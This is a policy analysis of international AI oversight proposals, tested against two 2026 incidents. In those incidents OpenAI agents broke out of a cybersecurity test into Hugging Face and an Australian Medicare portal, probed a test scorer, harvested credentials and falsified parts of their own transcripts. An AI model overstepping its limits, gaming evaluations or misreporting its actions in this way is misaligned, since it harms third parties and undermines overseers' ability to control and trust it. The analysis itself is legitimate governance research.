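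That plan may now conflict with American policy. On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he did this, one government would have jurisdiction over both the developers and their computers. That would make "the state concerned" in a treaty easier to identify, but other countries would have even less control over what happened there.

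### China's preference for the United Nations

China wants governments to agree on AI rules by consensus under the United Nations. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports UN discussions on an international AI institution, respect for national sovereignty, and an equal right for every country to develop AI. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

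This position appeals to countries that Pax Silica leaves out, and it sounds more international than the American one. But a body that works by consensus cannot act against a member that objects, so China could support one without risking an unwelcome inspection. Consensus also let opponents of the Swiss nuclear safety amendment veto it.

China accepted challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its preference for consensus does not show that it would refuse every inspection. But that treaty covers weapons that every party had agreed to give up, and neither China nor the United States has offered to give up frontier AI.

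### The US-China incident channel

Despite these differences, the two main host states have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed this to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a system for flagging incidents that threaten national security. Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), presumably because a dispute about them could have blocked it.

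Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up the channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November. But Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not "integrate" with China while his country was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The channel was still not working in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent said the governments would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to send warnings and to share ways of testing advanced models.

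Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day in Washington, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what these would contain or when negotiators would draft them. This was a marked change of tone for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China to win. KJZZ notes that the announcement followed a series of technology outages in the United States and midterm elections in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited data centre construction.

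Bessent described a second understanding, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling it one of the major achievements of the trip. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). By late November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

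An incident channel is useful even without treaty powers. If an American model attacked Chinese computers during a test, a prompt call could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government. But the host state would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, and it would have a strong incentive to wait until it had the problem under control. The United States and China have published neither a reporting deadline nor a definition of a serious incident. They could make the channel much more useful by agreeing on a few events that always require a call, such as a model gaining access to computers in the other country.

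### Which powers governments would share

None of these governments has published a full list of the powers it would keep, so the right-hand column below is partly inferred from what their offers leave out.

| Government | Would share | Would keep national |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the Council of Europe Convention | Reports, information and recommendations | Laws, supervision, remedies and all security matters |
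| Signatories of the Call for Control | Standards, incident reports, expertise and perhaps verification | Penalties and decisions to stop a model |
| United States | Warnings and testing methods with China, supply-chain security with partners | Regulation of its companies and decisions about the pace of development |
| China | Rule-making by consensus at the United Nations, warnings to the United States | Regulation of its companies and consent to any international check |

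Governments are most willing to share information and least willing to share decisions. A host state gives up little by sharing a warning if it can choose when to do so. Verification is more intrusive because it lets others discover what the host state would rather not report. Among these positions, only the Call mentions verification. "Joint guardrails" might include some form of it, but neither president has said anything to suggest that they will.

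A domestic-first clause would be a larger concession than its name suggests. The United States and China currently face no binding international check on their frontier developers, so even a clause that gave them several weeks to investigate before an outside body could act would take away some of the freedom they have now. Negotiators may fairly see the clause as protecting sovereignty if the alternative is an inspectorate with immediate access to every developer. But both governments would still have to be persuaded that they were getting something in return, most obviously the same access to each other's developers.

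## Draft treaties and proposals for frontier AI

Governments have left most details of international AI oversight open, and researchers and campaigners have proposed their own. Four of these proposals differ widely in how much freedom they would give a host state to act alone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that the United States should build its own system before it seeks international rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would have national regulators oversee companies and an international body certify each country's regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause a developer's work. The strictest proposal is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which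 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

None of the four appears to contain a domestic-first clause in the strict sense, but the five questions bring out how they differ:

| Question | Build at home first | Certify states | Conditional treaty | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
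| What must the state do first? | License private bodies to inspect developers | Regulate its companies to an international standard | Put large training runs under audit | Enforce the ban and register its chips |
| Who judges whether it is enough? | The state itself | An international certification body | A network of safety institutes | An international agency |
| By when? | No date | Before it gets a certificate | When a model passes the threshold | 120 days for the chip register |
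| What may the international body do meanwhile? | There is no such body | Withhold the certificate | Oversee the audits | Refuse training runs, inspect sites and tighten limits |
| What follows if the state fails? | Nothing internationally | Other states can ban its AI and goods made with it | A pause, if the risks are unacceptable | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, attack |

### National rules first, for export later

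Ball sees no current path to a global system for overseeing advanced AI, because the United States and China are in a long struggle over many issues, including technical standards, and international institutions are weakening. He also argues that every country has a right to decide how it uses such a general technology, short of truly catastrophic harm, and that it is unclear how anyone could enforce that limit without monitoring AI use worldwide. He doesn't oppose diplomacy. He thinks brief opportunities for cooperation may arise, and that the United States is most likely to seize them if it already has a working system that other countries can copy.

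In his system, a legislature would set up a commission to license private inspectors. Each inspector would publish safety and security standards and annually audit any developer that opted in. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage inspectors from competing for customers by being lenient, the commission could withdraw the licence of any inspector that ignored violations.

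If a customer used a certified company's model to defraud pensioners, the victims could not sue the developer, but they probably could if the model escaped from a test and defrauded them by itself. Ball gave almost exactly this example more than a year before the AI break-ins of 2026.

Ball would regulate AI developers rather than their individual models, because developers update models almost weekly and any threshold soon goes out of date. Inspectors could therefore examine models that a company uses only in-house, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. Ball also expects private bodies to work across borders more easily than governments do. An inspector licensed in Washington might audit a developer's London office without waiting for a treaty.

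Ball's sequence sets no endpoint for the domestic stage. The United States decides for itself when its system is ready, and people abroad share the risk in the meantime.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wrote in July that the United States had no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models, and no proportionate remedies when it found a problem. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it could not provide two of its models to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both off for everyone, and the public regained access to one of them on 30 June. Customers in other countries also lost access, and their governments had no say in the decision.

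Bills on frontier AI have repeatedly stalled in congressional committees, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, and the administration also wants to override state laws. The White House accord of September 2026 includes outside auditors similar to the private inspectors in Ball's plan, but not the public commission that would supervise them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing.

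OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a federal framework that builds on existing state laws. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects a strong AI law to be hard to pass even after large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections. Supporters could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67, along with 290 votes in the House of Representatives, where the Democrats will have at least 250 seats. The domestic stage could easily last until the next president takes office in 2029.

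Ball argues against beginning with a treaty because none is on offer. That argument was strong in April 2025, but it is a little weaker now that Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. A government can also prepare for both a domestic law and a treaty. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States improve its own understanding of automated AI research and speed up the development of verification technology for states that don't trust each other. If talks opened suddenly, American negotiators would have a domestic law to copy and a way to verify compliance with an agreement.

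### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that national and regional rules will fall short without international coordination. Their plan would still leave each government to regulate its own developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each government's oversight met international standards, and would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or AI projects. Other states could enforce those standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

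If a country let its developers skip safety tests, for instance, it could lose its certificate. Its trading partners would then refuse its chatbots, and perhaps also cars that manufacturers in a third country had designed using its AI models.

Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' supervision of airlines, and the United States can stop a country's airlines from adding American routes if its government supervises them poorly. An airline with a good safety record then suffers for its government's failings, which gives it a reason to lobby for a better regulator. AI developers might lobby their governments for the same reason.

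Certification comes closer to a domestic-first clause than the other three designs. The state acts first, outsiders decide whether it has done enough, and it faces consequences if it has not. A certifier could have refused to certify Japan years before Fukushima because the country's nuclear regulator was not independent. But a certificate covers a country's whole system, and a good system can still mishandle a particular case. If a model escaped in a certified country, other governments could learn very little from the certificate about whether officials had secured the logs. A treaty would need a separate power to deal with individual incidents.

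Other countries seem unlikely to impose trade penalties on the United States. So many products depend on American models that an import ban could hurt the importing country more than the exporter, and customs officers can't tell whether engineers designed a part with an uncertified model. Trade penalties are more credible against small countries, but these host hardly any frontier developers.

Trager and colleagues answer part of this objection by letting each importing state pass its own ban, so a group of states could begin without the uncertified country's consent. The plan would also put pressure on a developer that kept a dangerous model off foreign markets. Once the developer's country lost its certificate, the ban would cover all of that country's AI, including products the developer wanted to sell abroad. This pressure would still depend on enough large markets joining.

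The plan also doesn't cover military AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a project into its defence ministry. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) defends the focus on civilian AI because it appears to be ahead of military AI. Civilian AI still seems to be ahead, but that could change if governments began to take over frontier projects, and a strict civilian regime would give them one more reason to do so.

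PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a newer plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that also relies on trade. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to developers that accepted mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent audits. They could build on the Call for Control, which more than 30 leaders had backed by late October. Because a company could meet these conditions even if its own government did nothing, the plan is easier to start than certification but puts much less pressure on the host state to regulate.

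### A pause ordered by safety institutes

Before proposing their own treaty, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals others had made since 2023. Most would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set number of operations. That number ranges from 10²¹ in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10²⁵ in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. Companies would have to stop developing models above that threshold, so their host states would have nothing to regulate there.

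Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would require audits of models above its threshold, and of their developers' information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. Countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States have set up such institutes to study and test advanced models. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues call the treaty "conditional" because it pauses nothing until then. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* traces the idea to an article the group had published in *Time* the year before. Two of the paper's three writers belong to the group.

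The network's voting rule would largely determine how much sovereignty a host state kept. Suppose the British and Japanese institutes think an American model is too dangerous and the American institute disagrees. If each institute decides for its own country, development continues and the host state has judged its own case. If the majority decides, foreign officials have stopped an American company, which the US government would find very hard to accept. Negotiators could exclude the host state's institute from the vote but let it present evidence first. The Chemical Weapons Convention already excludes both the accuser and the accused from votes on whether to stop an inspection. Governments would also have to change their laws, because most safety institutes began as testing bodies with no power to give companies orders.

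A pause requires evidence, and the tests that would supply it are still crude. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every way in which AI might cause harm. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the work of Righetti, a researcher who notes that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model that answers biology questions correctly may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti recommends first identifying results that would convince policymakers, such as those of a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help, and then designing tests to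 produce them.

Because the tests are so uncertain, who bears the burden of proof could decide most cases. If the institutes have to show that a model is dangerous, development continues whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", so an inconclusive result would stop development. Nuclear safeguards are a precedent because the IAEA's Board does not have to prove that a state has diverted material.

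Scholefield and colleagues accept that the tests are immature. They combine them with audits of security and governance, which inspectors can begin now, and want a flexible structure that can adapt as research improves. The treaty would be useful from the start, since auditors can already check who has access to a model and whether the company keeps its logs. But a company with good security and records can still build a dangerous model, so the decision to pause would continue to depend on the tests, which work less well than the rest of the audit.

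### A ban run by an international agency

MIRI's draft treaty would ban building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI presents the text as an illustration and its numbers as guesses that need further study. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors and a director-general. A 15-member Executive Council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members.

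The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so developers could no longer train new models at today's frontier. Developers must report runs of 10²² operations or more to the agency before starting them, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not reply within 30 days.

The silence rule protects developers from delays like the International Criminal Court's in the Philippine case. But under this rule, an agency with too few experts would approve runs it had never examined. Even the EU's AI Office began enforcement with few safety staff, and a world agency would have many more plans to read.

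A limit on training also needs a limit on unmonitored computers. The draft requires monitoring for any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen of these can together perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster would need at least

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

to reach the ban, or about two years of running at full speed without a break. The same cluster could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² in about a week. The chip limit therefore makes it very slow to break the ban in secret, but it does little to stop a small laboratory from skipping a report.

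Within 120 days of the treaty coming into force, governments would have to give the agency a register of their larger clusters, with locations, chip types and serial numbers where available. They would update it at least every 90 days and announce transfers of AI chips 14 days in advance. The agency would monitor the clusters continuously, possibly with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the work that operators had declared. If it could not tell what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. Nuclear inspectors also check governments' records of their nuclear material, but the IAEA has never had this much control over civilian industry.

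The limits would need frequent revision. Ball puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year, a fivefold gain. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take only 4 × 10²³ in two years, well below the banned level. Miotti and Wasil's draft has governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold, which may be too slow. Under MIRI's draft, the director-general could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If the Council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes would be enough, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have a veto.

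### What MIRI's draft leaves to states

MIRI's treaty would require states to pass the bans into national law, punish violations, protect whistleblowers and set up a domestic agency to deal with researchers. But the international agency would itself approve large training runs and monitor chips from day to day, whether or not the host state was carrying out its own duties well.

A government that received a complaint from another would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The agency could inspect a suspected site without waiting for that explanation, provided it had credible information. It could do so at a government's request or on the basis of its own analysis, so a rival government would not have to make the accusation. The host state would have to grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving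 it. That power would have helped the inspectors who chased an Iraqi convoy in 1991.

Under MIRI's draft, an inspection needs the approval of a majority of the Council, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless that treaty's Executive Council votes to block it. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. MIRI expects the agency to keep lists of approved names, but an uncooperative government could approve very few. The draft also caps inspections at 20 a year in any one country, though the Council could change the limit.

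### Force as the last resort

If sanctions and appeals failed, or there was no time for them, MIRI's treaty would allow any party to take "protective actions" against a state or company trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking them would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop.

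Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against AI treaties by citing the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There were five recognised nuclear powers when states ratified it, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The article credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with limiting the spread. MIRI concedes that several countries still got the bomb, but notes that people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Because MIRI believes that even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many, its draft goes further than the nuclear treaty by cutting off chips to countries that don't join and allowing force against them.

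Allowing governments to attack data centres in other countries makes the treaty harder to evade but creates a more serious danger. A government could act on mistaken evidence and attack a country that might have nuclear weapons. Parties would agree not to retaliate against a measured action, but countries outside the treaty would not be bound by that agreement. The draft also would not settle whether the attack was legal. It invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but governments and lawyers have long disputed whether that right covers threats that are not yet imminent.

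MIRI replies, in effect, that the alternative is worse, comparing one country outside the treaty building a superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange. Anyone who accepts this comparison may find the risk of a strike tolerable. The draft requires the Council to review every protective action, including an attack, but does not require it to approve one beforehand. The accuser would therefore be able to act first, whereas a domestic-first clause gives the accused state that opportunity.

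A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of chips. It would remain a possible target after leaving. The rule is meant to address threats of withdrawal like North Korea's, but enforcing it against a determined government could still require force.

### Proposals from 2026

The warnings and incidents of 2026 prompted more proposals, and most give international bodies a role from the start. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later draft agreement, published in May, describes the same basic structure, with one threshold for monitoring training and another for banning it. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that the American government's tests and export controls fall far short and that only an international ban would be enough.

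Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a "hardwired pause" in which chip factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. The plan relies on a highly concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. A treaty built on this plan would need to define "the state concerned" differently. The Dutch government has no leading AI developer to supervise, but it could do more to slow frontier training than most governments that have one. The researchers behind the plan concede that nobody may be able to detect small-scale training on a single computer. They say training well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which is much harder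 to hide.

In September, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton 2026) argued that company leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. In November, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly 2026) argued that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If that is correct, a treaty could give host states more definite duties than the Kyoto Protocol's "supplemental" rule did.

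*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) considers a framework convention like the Council of Europe's. Later protocols can supplement such a convention, so states could join before agreeing on who may inspect whom. However, states that wanted no inspections might never sign the protocol that provided for them.

The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes several concurrent layers of governance. Countries with frontier laboratories would pass binding laws, and internationally agreed thresholds would trigger tests before a model's release. Governments would have to report incidents across borders, and only the most capable systems would face inspections like the IAEA's. This division is probably the most realistic among the newer proposals, because it limits the most intrusive checks to a few models. It still faces American opposition.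 At the UN Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI.

The column also presents Chinese membership as essential. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and developers across Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on them. Once such a model is public, no government can recall it, so a clause giving the host state the first chance to act would have to apply before release.

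## Two AI incidents of 2026 tested against the clauses

In June and July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government data portal and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI intended neither break-in. Both are well documented, so we can work out when an international body could have acted under each of the older rules and what it could have changed. The exercise assumes a treaty that covers models in testing and has the United States and Australia as parties.

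### The attack on Hugging Face

The United States had power over the developer, since OpenAI is a San Francisco company. It was also the main state harmed, because Hugging Face is American too, though its founders are French and it is partly based in Paris. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
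|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal server during a cybersecurity test, and they let the test continue | OpenAI |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of the server, and shut it down | OpenAI |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
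| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, but does not know whose model was behind it | The public |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

For several days each company had only part of the evidence. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

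OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It reported that the whole family of models was shut down by 23 July, but then found another version and switched it off on 29 July.

Most of the national action came from American states. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said Hugging Face had told the FBI, asked OpenAI to preserve its records, and demanded that it stop such tests until it could keep them under control. Alabama opened an investigation on 24 August, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). US Representative Casar (2026), a Democrat, complained on 2 September that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested.

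OpenAI published its report on 26 August. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published their own the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas the attorneys general had written that the purpose was to steal an answer key.

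### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the host state and the harmed state were different. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was not believed to have reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

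Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that began after the Hugging Face attack. At 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon, began checking it after the weekend and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

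Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time. His government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency. It also considered whether anyone had committed a crime. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long". According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts".

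### The earliest dates for international action

The table gives the earliest dates on which three types of rule would have allowed an international body to act.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for national proceedings | 21 August 2026 if no state claims the case, otherwise early 2027 | 24 October 2026 if no state claims the case, otherwise spring 2027 |
| 24-hour deadlines | 17 July | 14 September |
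| Inspection at another state's request | About 22 July | About 12 September |

Even the fastest rule in each case would have brought in outsiders four days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and about 85 days after the agent entered the Medicare portal.

### Waiting for national proceedings

The court-style dates follow the International Criminal Court's timetable. A state has one month to claim a case, and if the court defers to that state, a review is set for six months later. If the body had notified the United States on 21 July, the month would have ended on 21 August. By then the US government could have cited both the report to the FBI and the attorneys general's letter, and soon afterwards Alabama's investigation.

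It is less clear whether action by Iowa or Alabama should count as action by the United States. A treaty would have to settle this, because in a federal country the states may investigate a developer while the national government does nothing. The letter would probably meet a requirement that national authorities look into the same conduct, because although it relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, it also asked for records of OpenAI's testing safeguards and earlier unauthorised intrusions.

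A rule that depended on the victim's own lawsuit would have worked even less well. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A company that takes this view may never sue, which would leave no national remedy to exhaust.

Under a clause modelled on the International Criminal Court's rule, Australia's own investigation might have kept out an international body that could have helped it get evidence from California. If only the host state's proceedings counted, Australia would have had to wait for American officials to investigate a break-in at an Australian agency. Negotiators could avoid both results by letting the harmed state investigate without losing its right to international help.

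By early 2027 an international inquiry could still establish who was responsible, but it would be far too late to contain anything. An interim order to preserve evidence would have been more useful, and the body could have issued one on 21 July, 13 days before the attorneys general made their request. The order would have needed careful wording because OpenAI was already wiping and rebuilding compromised machines, a sensible security measure that can destroy evidence unless someone copies the machines first.

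### Deadlines of 24 hours

Under a rule like the one for disease outbreaks, the body could have acted on Hugging Face's public statement. On 16 July it would have asked the United States to verify the report, and it would have had a reply by 17 July. The reply would have contained little information, since nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible. But the body could then have sent the technical traces of the attack to every host state and asked developers to search their systems for those traces.

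This might have brought OpenAI's discovery forward by two or three days. On 19 July, agents were still breaking into further parts of OpenAI's network, where they read 956 stored passwords and keys. An earlier match could have prevented that. The estimate assumes that Hugging Face had found the OpenAI server name by 17 July, but the published accounts show only that it had found the name by 20 July.

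The body could also have helped Hugging Face analyse the attack. The company first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it used a freely downloadable model instead. An international body could arrange access to commercial models for investigators in advance, much as the World Health Organization offers to help a state assess an outbreak.

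The Medicare break-in would probably have been reportable even though Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called its impact relatively minor. The health rules require an event to meet at least two of four tests, and the break-in met two. It was unusual, as the first of its kind in Australia, and it had already crossed a border.

Services Australia read the email at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September. With 48 hours to assess it and 24 more to report, the government would have had until Monday afternoon to tell the international body. Staff would have had to work through the weekend, and senior officials would probably have learned of the incident about five days sooner than they did. Other governments could then have checked their own data portals. Starting the 48 hours when the email arrived, as several governments once proposed for disease outbreaks, would have made the deadline about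 35 hours earlier and given Services Australia a reason to check that inbox more than once a day.

### Inspection at another state's request

A government can request a challenge inspection only if it knows which site to name. Before 21 July, no government could have known to send inspectors to OpenAI. France might have asked for an inspection that day because part of Hugging Face is in Paris, and with 12 hours' notice a team could have arrived on 22 July. The team would have been too late to stop the attack, but it could have checked whether OpenAI had shut everything down. The company did not find the last version of the model until a week later.

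The METR and Redwood researchers did something close to an inspection, though OpenAI invited them. They arrived on 29 July for a planned two days but spent six days on the premises over three visits, because OpenAI gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record. An inspector who relied only on a developer's logs could therefore be misled even if the company was honest.

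OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-ins on its own network and the quality of its planned fixes. It could also redact non-public information, although the researchers said that, except where noted, the redactions had not affected anything important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their findings. An inspector with a treaty right of access would not have needed an invitation, and so would not have had this concern.

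A treaty inspection might not be quick either. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

Australia could have requested an inspection as soon as it read OpenAI's email, though it would more plausibly have waited until 15 September, when its staff had confirmed the weakness. Inspectors could then have checked OpenAI's account of what else its agents had done. Marles said in September that the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of those websites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later account based on the tabled documents, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Inspectors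 could have used OpenAI's logs to resolve this discrepancy.

But Australia may not have wanted to accuse the United States. OpenAI had admitted the break-in and offered a briefing with supporting evidence, and Albanese could complain directly to Altman. It is hard to imagine Australia demanding a challenge inspection of an ally over a statistics portal when no government has ever requested one over chemical weapons.

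### When the company has not noticed or has not told anyone

News of the Medicare break-in took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. A deadline for governments could have shortened only the last nine days of that delay.

| Period | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 | A duty on the company to monitor its agents |
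| OpenAI's record until its email | At least 29 | A reporting deadline for the company |
| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 | A deadline for the government |

The United States could not report incidents it did not know about, and it had no reliable way of learning about them. Fortune (2026) noted in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. It also reported that Pat Ryan, another member of Congress, had complained that OpenAI refused to answer when he and Casar asked whether it knew of cases like the Hugging Face attack. At that point OpenAI had known about the Medicare break-in for almost four weeks.

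California law requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed anyway.

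The EU's AI Act requires reports on serious incidents "without undue delay", and an accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for cybersecurity breaches. A five-day limit from 12 August would have required notice by 17 August, 24 days before Australia received one. OpenAI showed it can move this fast when it told the maker of the software on its compromised server about a security flaw on 6 July, the day after its staff discovered the compromise. Governments could build something for AI incidents similar to software companies' established practice of reporting flaws to one another.

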